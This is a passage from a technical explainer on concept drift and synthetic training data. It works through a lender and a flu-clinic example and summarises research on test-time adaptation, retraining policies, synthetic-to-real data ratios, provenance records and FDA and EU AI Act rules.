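A positive score predicts repayment. After training on the synthetic data, a is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and s is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. When the features agree, the score has magnitude 2.94 + 1.39 = 4.33, and raising both weights increases the model's confidence most effectively. When they disagree, the score has magnitude 2.94 − 1.39 = 1.55 and its sign matches A's, so raising a and lowering s increases confidence.

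The strength of each push is the size of the score times p(1 − p), where p is the model's confidence. This is 0.056 when the features agree and 0.224 when they disagree. Weighting these figures by how often each case occurs among current applicants gives the direction of the first update:

change in a ∝ 0.56 × 0.056 + 0.44 × 0.224 = +0.13

change in s ∝ 0.56 × 0.056 − 0.44 × 0.224 = −0.07

The model therefore relies more on A and less on S, although S is now the better predictor. Its accuracy stays at 60%, but it becomes more confident when A and S disagree, and it is right in only 27% of those cases.

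*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) tested Tent on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the bird's species in training. Tent barely changed average accuracy but reduced accuracy on the worst group from 64.9% to 54.1%. In that group, the model was least accurate on the quarter of images with the lowest entropy, so keeping only confident predictions would not have helped.

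The paper's own method, DeYO, cuts each image into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the bird's shape but keeps much of the colour and texture. If the model's prediction barely changes, it probably did not depend on the shape, so DeYO does not train the model on that image. Worst-group accuracy rose to 73.9%. This works because the researchers knew that shape was a reliable feature, and the lender would need to know the same about S.

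### Training for plausible future changes

Another approach is to prepare a model for change before deployment. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ADAPT, a method for medical models that needs some labelled data from the current period but none afterwards.

1. Fit a separate model, such as a logistic regression, to each past year and to part of the current data.
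2. Form mixtures by taking weighted averages of the models' coefficients.
3. Keep the mixtures that predict the rest of the current data well enough. These represent plausible futures.
4. Choose the model that does best in the worst of those futures, compared with the current-year model. An approximation reduces this to finding the mixture closest to the current-year model.

The cut-off in step 3 is the average of the losses of the current-year model and the best mixture of past models on the held-out current data. If the current-year model has the lower loss, it passes the cut-off, and the approximation in step 4 returns it. ADAPT therefore relies on past models mainly when there is too little current data to produce a good model.

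Hospitals need to keep only the coefficients from past years, not patients' records. The method assumes that future relations between inputs and outcomes will resemble mixtures of past and present ones, and that the distribution of inputs will stay the same. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would need other measures. If A had matched the lender's labels 90% of the time in every past year, every mixture would follow A.

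The researchers tested ADAPT on predicting suicide attempts within a year among patients with mental health diagnoses. They trained models on real records from the Massachusetts hospital system Mass General Brigham, and tested them there and at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. The study period included a change of diagnostic coding system and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The table gives average AUCs. The "2020" columns cover models trained for earlier years and tested on patients from 2020.

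| Method | Mass General Brigham, same year | Mass General Brigham, 2020 | Duke, same year | Duke, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 0.846 | 0.800 |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.818 | 0.771 |
| TransGLM (draws on similar past years) | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.821 | 0.770 |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.758 |
| Maximin (guards against the worst past year) | 0.730 | 0.808 | 0.749 | 0.730 |

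ADAPT did best in every column. Xiong and colleagues also measured ageing, the percentage of a new model's advantage over random guessing that an older model had lost. At Mass General Brigham, ADAPT lost 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight, compared with 5.1% and 12.1% for pooling. Maximin lost only 5.2% after eight years, but it was less accurate to begin with.

ADAPT also performed best on patients from the training year, so part of its advantage comes from making better use of scarce data. Its performance declined more slowly over time, which is better evidence that it resists drift. Both results come from one prediction task, and none of the models was trained on synthetic data.

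### Choosing a correction

Different corrections can give conflicting answers from the same unlabelled data. In the flu example, 13.5% of patients have a fever in summer and 31% in winter. Suppose a clinic knows only these two figures and how fever and flu are related in summer.

| Assumption | Estimated share of winter patients with flu | Chance that a feverish patient has flu |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 10% | 30% |
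| Label shift | 30% | 77% |

Both assumptions fit the fever figures exactly, so collecting data from more unlabelled patients would not help the clinic choose between them. If the clinic recorded more symptoms, it might be able to rule out label shift, because under label shift the symptoms would have to change together in a particular way. It could never rule out covariate shift from inputs alone, because that assumption allows almost any change in them.

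Test-time adaptation can also conflict with label-shift correction. If most patients in a batch have flu, balancing the predictions between classes makes them less accurate.

Knowing what causes what can help in deciding whether to assume label shift or covariate shift. Lipton and colleagues note that label shift is plausible when the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and that covariate shift suits cases where the inputs cause the label. If a hidden factor affects both, neither assumption holds. This may be true of the lender, since a recession can change both where people work and whether they repay.

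A few labels can show whether the change is covariate shift or label shift, even when a large unlabelled sample is consistent with both. If the clinic tested 20 feverish patients for flu, it would expect about 6 positive results under covariate shift and about 15 under label shift.

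## Retraining and regenerating the synthetic data

Once enough recent borrowers have repaid or defaulted, the lender can use their outcomes to correct its model. The model still relies on A (work in a growing industry), although S (repayment of an earlier loan) is now the better predictor. The table compares five ways to correct the model, assuming plentiful recent labels.

| Response | Main cost | Gap it closes | Best accuracy on current applicants |
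|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on more rows from the old generator | Computing | Neither | 60% |
| Recalibrate on recent labels | Waiting for labels | Neither | 70% |
| Fine-tune on recent real data | Labels and a short training run | Both, if training lasts long enough | 80% |
| Train a new model on recent real data | More labels and a full training run | Both | 80% |
| Refit the generator, regenerate and retrain | All of the above, plus fitting and checking a generator | Time gap only | 80%, if S stays more reliable than A in the new rows |

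More rows from the old generator only teach the model the old relation more precisely.

Recalibration changes the probabilities attached to a model's scores. Standard methods keep the scores in the same order, so the lender's model would still rank an applicant with only A at least as high as one with only S, even though their true chances of repayment are now 27% and 73%. The best correction that preserves the order gives both applicants 50%, and no cut-off on the corrected scores predicts repayment correctly more than 70% of the time. Recalibration is enough when the ranking is still sound, as in the flu example.

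Fine-tuning starts from the old model's weights, which are 2.94 for A and 1.39 for S in the logistic regression described earlier. In current data, the correct weight for A is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the correct weight for S is still 1.39. When A and S disagree, the model's prediction matches S only once A's weight falls below 1.39, so stopping training before then leaves every predicted label unchanged.

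Refitting the generator requires recent records, and the lender could train a model on those records directly. Generating new synthetic data makes sense if the people who build the model aren't allowed to see real records, or if they need more examples of a rare class. Otherwise, it introduces a new mismatch between the synthetic and real data for little benefit.

### Recent records or all records

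Discarding old records has a drawback too, because the model then has less to learn from. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) trained standard methods on dated records in three ways and tested them on later periods, using eight artificial datasets with strong shifts and ten real ones. The table gives average AUCs for CatBoost and a similar method, LightGBM.

| Training records | CatBoost, artificial | CatBoost, real | LightGBM, artificial | LightGBM, real |
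|---|---|---|---|---|
| All periods, with dates | 0.730 | 0.796 | 0.687 | 0.778 |
| All periods, without dates | 0.613 | 0.794 | 0.617 | 0.778 |
| Latest period only | 0.684 | 0.752 | 0.662 | 0.706 |

Using only the latest period worked better than pooling all periods without dates on the artificial data, but clearly worse on the real data, probably because the real shifts were milder and the datasets were small. Keeping every period and including the dates was best or tied for best in all four columns, so it is worth trying before discarding older records.

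A developer with old synthetic rows and new real ones can also choose the order of training. *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on real data after synthetic training beat simple mixing in 69 of 89 configurations. The first 10% of real data brought the largest gains. In the Korean cancer study, however, fine-tuning helped significantly in only four of 12 settings.

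### How old synthetic rows outweigh recent evidence

In the earlier mixing example, the lender's model followed A until there were more than 750 current applicants for every 1,000 old synthetic rows, or about 43% of the total weight. With 100,000 synthetic rows, the model would need more than 75,000 current applicants to switch to S. If it were trained only on current applicants, 100 would be enough. S would be right and A wrong for about 32 of them, and A would be right and S wrong for about 12, so the model would choose S more than 99% of the time.

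The lender can avoid collecting 75,000 outcomes by giving each recent row more weight. With 1,000 recent rows, each must count more than 75 times as much as a synthetic row. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a way to do this for object detection. It fixes the real images' share of the training loss, so adding synthetic images does not reduce the real images' total weight. The paper sets that share at one half and uses ten synthetic images for each real one.

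A share of one half would barely switch the lender's model from A to S. When the features disagree, the model would give S's answer a probability of 54%, although that answer is right 73% of the time. With only 100 recent applicants, random variation in the sample would still leave the model following A about one time in five. Here the old synthetic rows make the result less reliable than training on the 100 recent applicants alone.

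### The best ratio of synthetic to real data

Synthetic data reduces noise when real data is scarce but pulls the model towards the generator's mistakes. *Beyond Real Data* analyses this trade-off with a training loss of the form

(1 − λ) × average loss on real data + λ × expected loss on synthetic data

where λ is the synthetic share. For kernel regression, a method that fits smooth curves, the paper derives the best number of synthetic records M for N real ones. If the curves are very smooth, the result is close to

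M ∝ (1 + σ²/D)^(1/4) × N^(3/4)

Here σ² is the noise in the real labels, and D measures how much the generator's relation between inputs and labels differs from the true one. The best number of synthetic records increases with σ² and decreases with D. With 16 times as many real records, it is only eight times as large, so the best ratio of synthetic to real records halves. This ratio tends to zero as the amount of real data grows, which agrees with a result in *Strong Model Collapse* for synthetic data that differs from real data by a fixed amount.

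For the lender, D should measure the distance to the current relation, so it grows as the generator ages, even if the generator never changes.

The researchers tested the theory on brain scans from people with multiple sclerosis. They trained a program to mark out lesions in 100 real scans, then added between a quarter and eight times as many synthetic images. Error on 20 other real scans first fell and then rose, and was lowest at about two synthetic images per real one. When they stopped the generator early to make noisier images, the fall and rise became sharper. Adding more real scans always reduced the error.

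Two details limit what a developer can conclude from this. The generator had trained on the remaining scans from the same source, so its images could pass on information that the 100 scans lacked. The formula's predicted ratio also depended on the scale of the pixel values. It was 1.96 with the original values, close to the observed 2, but 0.12 after standard rescaling.

In a second experiment, the real training scans came from one organisation and the test scans from another. The error bound for this case contains the terms

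λ × distance from synthetic to target + (1 − λ) × distance from real to target

so the data closer to the target should get more weight. Synthetic images helped considerably when the generator had learned from the target organisation's scans and worked well. When its images were noisy, adding more real scans from the wrong organisation was better. The same reasoning applies to time. A generator fitted to recent records deserves more weight than old real records, and recent real records deserve more than an old generator.

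*Beyond Real Data* suggests using one to two synthetic examples per real one if the generator is good. With the lender's old generator, two would be too many, because current applicants would have only a third of the weight, less than the 43% they need, and the model would still follow A.

The best ratio of synthetic to real data varies widely between tasks. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) tried 30 ratios for counting the branches of canola plants in images. The average error was 1.069 branches with real images alone and 0.988 with seven synthetic images for each real one. Results were similar up to 18 synthetic images per real one but became worse than real-only training beyond about 22. Smoothing the mix of branch counts in the synthetic images gave an error of 0.912, the lowest in the study.

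### Repeated rounds of retraining

A developer who retrains regularly may combine each new batch of real data with synthetic data from the previous model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that if the real and synthetic batches are always the same size, the best weight for the real batch is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

Estimating an average shows where this number comes from. Suppose each batch has n records with variance v, and the synthetic batch gets weight u. After many rounds, the variance of the estimate settles at

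(v/n) × (1 − 2u + 2u²) / (1 − u²)

The variance is lowest at u = 0.382, where it equals 0.618 v/n, compared with v/n for the latest real batch alone. The synthetic batch carries information from earlier real data, and it reduces the variance as long as u is below 2/3.

A memory is less useful when the average is moving. If the true average rises by δ every round, the estimate at u = 0.382 lags behind by 0.618δ, and its expected squared error is

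0.618 v/n + 0.382 δ²

This is lower than v/n only if δ² is less than v/n. At this weight, the synthetic data therefore helps only while the change per round is smaller than the standard error of a single real batch. Larger batches make that condition harder to meet.

### Training on synthetic tasks that change over time

Synthetic data can also prepare a model for change if the change is part of the data. Helli and colleagues built on TabPFN, a neural network that takes in an entire labelled table and predicts the labels of new rows in one pass. It learns to do this from millions of synthetic tables. Their version, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, learns from tables whose relations shift:

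1. A program draws a random causal model, a network in which some variables determine others.
2. A second random network takes the date as input and changes the strength of a few of those links.
3. The program generates dated rows and picks some variables as features and another as the label.
4. TabPFN practises predicting the labels of held-out rows from labelled ones.

The researchers repeated this for about 30.7 million tables. The model needs no further training on a real table. If a relation has weakened steadily across the dated rows, the model can extend that trend to later dates. Given data from four periods of one artificial dataset, it correctly moved the boundary between classes in the next three, while the ordinary TabPFN mostly kept the old boundary.

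The table compares its results on later periods with the best result from any other method.

| Test data | Measure | Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 artificial datasets | Accuracy | 75.4% | 66.5% |
| 8 artificial datasets | AUC | 0.844 | 0.749 |
| 8 artificial datasets | Calibration error | 12.6 points | 16.4 points |
| 10 real datasets | Accuracy | 73.6% | 71.2% |
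| 10 real datasets | AUC | 0.822 | 0.820 |
| 10 real datasets | Calibration error | 6.2 points | 8.3 points |

Across all 18 datasets, the model's accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest competitor, but most of that gain came from the artificial data. On real data the model was better calibrated and slightly more accurate, but its AUC was essentially the same as the ordinary TabPFN's. Helli and colleagues point out that the artificial shifts were stronger on average and that real shifts are more complicated to extrapolate. The method is also limited to fairly small tables.

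If the lender had dated records in which A matched repayment 90%, 80% and then 70% of the time, a model like this could predict a further fall. Like ADAPT, it could not predict a change that did not show up in past records.

### Generators that break a correlation

Another way to prepare is to remove a suspect correlation from the synthetic data. In *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained image generators on celebrity photographs that included blond men but no blonde women. An ordinary diffusion model trained on these photographs sometimes added beards when prompted for blonde women, because it had learned to associate blond hair with men.

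The CoInD method adds a penalty during training whenever the combined effect of two attributes differs from the sum of their separate effects, so the generator learns to treat hair colour and gender as independent. The researchers generated 20,000 images with every combination of the two attributes equally common and trained a classifier to recognise blond hair.

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
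|---|---|---|
| Real images, ordinary training | 87.0% | 4.0% |
| Real images, best method for unseen combinations | 93.0% | 73.3% |
| Images from an ordinary diffusion model | 90.0% | 55.8% |
| Images from CoInD | 84.1% | 80.7% |

CoInD had the highest worst-group accuracy and the lowest overall accuracy. It also needs attribute labels and assumes that the attributes really are independent.

The lender would face a similar tradeoff. If its generator made A independent of repayment, the model would follow S and score 80% in every period, although following A would have scored 90% in the source period. If the lender had removed the link between S and repayment instead, the model would still follow A and score 60% now. The developer must choose which link to remove, and cannot tell from the source data alone which one is about to weaken.

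In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) do not name the attribute in advance. They group the training images of each class by visual similarity, fine-tune Stable Diffusion to imitate each group, and generate more images for the rare groups. They then retrain the classifier's last layer on a balanced synthetic set. Worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on the celebrity photographs and 79.1% on a third collection, up to 7.7 points above the best earlier methods that use no group labels.

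SAGE weakens the claim that someone must always identify the misleading feature first. It still needs that feature to be visible and prominent enough to form groups, and it needs rare combinations to be present in the training data. Some rare groups may reflect only pose or lighting. In the lender's table, balancing every group would go too far, because if all combinations of A and S were equally common among people who repay and people who don't, neither feature would predict repayment.

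### Simulated streams of data

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *CaDrift*, describe a simulator that produces a continuous stream of records from a causal model. The user can schedule different changes:

- Changing the distribution of variables that have no causes in the model produces a covariate shift.
- Replacing the function that determines the label produces a concept shift.
- Swapping two classes produces a severe concept shift.

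Each change can be sudden, gradual or recurring. Part of each record's random noise carries over to the next, so neighbouring records resemble each other, as they often do in real streams. In the experiments, classifiers usually lost accuracy after a change and then gradually recovered as they learned from new records.

Such a simulator lets a developer practice detection and retraining on data where the developer knows when the drift began, which is rare with real data. It may also help with training, since *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* reports that adding CaDrift's simulated data improved performance on real datasets. The paper also distinguishes changes by their cause. For example, if the patients who receive a treatment become sicker on average, the observed link between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as well as before.

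The lender could simulate a decline in the growing industries and check how quickly its alarms respond, but only if its simulator includes the state of those industries. Like Drift-Resilient TabPFN and CoInD, simulated streams are most useful when the developer has anticipated the form of the change or the feature involved.

### When to retrain

The simplest policy is to retrain on a fixed schedule. The developer can instead retrain when the recent error rate passes a threshold or when a drift detector raises an alarm. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs with a limited number of retrains. The table gives accuracy on artificial data after the drift began, for models that stayed fixed between retrains.

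| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Scheduled retraining clearly performed best under sudden and gradual drift. The threshold policy often used most of its retrains on random fluctuations before the drift began, while ADWIN left most of its allowed retrains unused when drift was gradual. The threshold policy led under recurring drift, but that lead could be due to chance.

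Dasari's design suited the fixed schedule because the drift always began halfway through, when the schedule still had about half of its retrains left. On a stream built from real loan records, the schedule scored 70.4%, the alarm 69.2% and the threshold 66.7%. Every outcome in the tests was available immediately, but a real lender would wait months or years for the loan outcomes.

Slow retraining can also cause a system to miss scheduled retrains. If a retrain takes 520 steps and the next is due after 500, the system skips every other one and completes only about ten of the 20 retrains it is allowed. When the model instead made a small update after every labelled record, no policy did noticeably better than never retraining. Dasari tested only linear models, so this may not hold for large neural networks.

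None of these policies weighs the benefit of retraining against its cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the total cost over T periods as

eN × (α × number of retrains + sum of the error rates in each period)

where e is the cost of one error, N is the number of predictions per period, and α is the cost of one retrain divided by eN. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 decisions a month, each error costs £100 and a retrain costs £50,000. Then α is 0.5. Cutting the error rate from 40% to 20% saves £20,000 a month and repays the cost in two and a half months. A cut of two points would take 25 months, and the new model might be outdated by then.

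Regol and colleagues also prove that the best plan includes at most T − √(α/L) retrains, where L is the most that the error rate can differ between two models trained one period apart. If L is 0.2 percentage points in the lender's case, √(0.5/0.002) is about 16, so retraining within a 12-month horizon is not worthwhile. Future error rates are unknown in practice, so their method forecasts them from the records of earlier models and accounts for the uncertainty. It beat existing methods on seven datasets.

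*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alarm based on a score called expected utility. One version trains a helper model on the original data, then trains it further on new inputs that the deployed model has labelled with high confidence. The score is the average difference between the helper's F1 scores in the two stages, and a score above 0.5 triggers retraining.

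In a test on locating devices from radio signals, this version detected eight of ten changed batches and raised no false alarms on 20 unchanged ones. The changes involved entirely new locations. This version would miss the lender's problem because the deployed model supplies the labels. The helper would score about 0.95 on the synthetic data and 1.00 on the confidently labelled applicants, a difference of only 0.05.

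### Testing the new model before it replaces the old one

The lender should compare both models on recent real applicants whose records it did not use to train either model or fit the generator. The original test data would lead it to choose the wrong model, because the old model still outperforms one that follows S, both on source-period records and on the old generator's output.

Comparing the old and new models on the same applicants takes few labels when the improvement is large. Among 100 current applicants, the new model should classify about 20 more correctly than the old one, with a standard error of about six. Small improvements take many more labels to confirm. If the two models disagree on 10% of applicants and the new one is two percentage points more accurate, the lender needs about 2,000 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

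*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) builds such a comparison into an automatic system. The system retrains only if a detector has found drift, enough labels are available and accuracy has fallen. Otherwise it alerts a person. Each new model must pass a two-stage trial before full release, and the system restores the old model if the new one fails. These checks protect against faulty data, such as readings from a broken sensor, that looks like drift and would teach the new model something false.

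On 13 streams, no other policy ranked significantly differently from the full system. When the penalty for a retrain was no greater than that for one wrong prediction, removing the trial improved the overall result on 11 streams, because delaying a good model did more harm than occasionally releasing a bad one. At higher retraining penalties, the full system beat alarm-based retraining, scheduled retraining and no response on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. Trials are therefore most useful when a bad release or an unnecessary retrain carries a high penalty.

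### Recording the age of synthetic rows

A developer can do much of this only if the synthetic rows carry dates. The date of the file is not enough, because a generator fitted to 2023 records can produce rows in 2026. Each row, or the batch it belongs to, should have a record of:

- the period and place of the source data
- the generator's version and settings
- the date of generation
- any deliberate changes, such as extra fraud cases

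Recording each synthetic row's source period lets the lender give older rows less weight or remove them once it learns that A is outdated. If the lender also records the generator's version, it can withdraw every row from a version that turns out to exaggerate a relation. Labeling rows as synthetic lets the lender exclude them from the next generator's training data, which reduces the risk of model collapse. If a generator learned from pooled data covering several years, the record should give the whole range, because no single year describes its rows.

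### Rules on planned changes and monitoring

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including those that use AI. Its final guidance on updating these devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can include planned updates in its original application and then make them without a new application each time. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

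According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, an earlier version of the guidance recommended that a plan cover the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely effects. For a model trained on synthetic data, a manufacturer could list refitting the generator as a planned change and specify a test on data from recent patients.

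The rules for devices that use generative AI are less settled. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on several topics, including how to monitor these devices after release. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers high-risk systems in many fields, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and its rules start to apply on dates that depend on the type of system. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. It sets no timetable for retraining, so the provider has to decide when a loss of accuracy justifies it. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider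 specified and documented at the first assessment don't require a new one.
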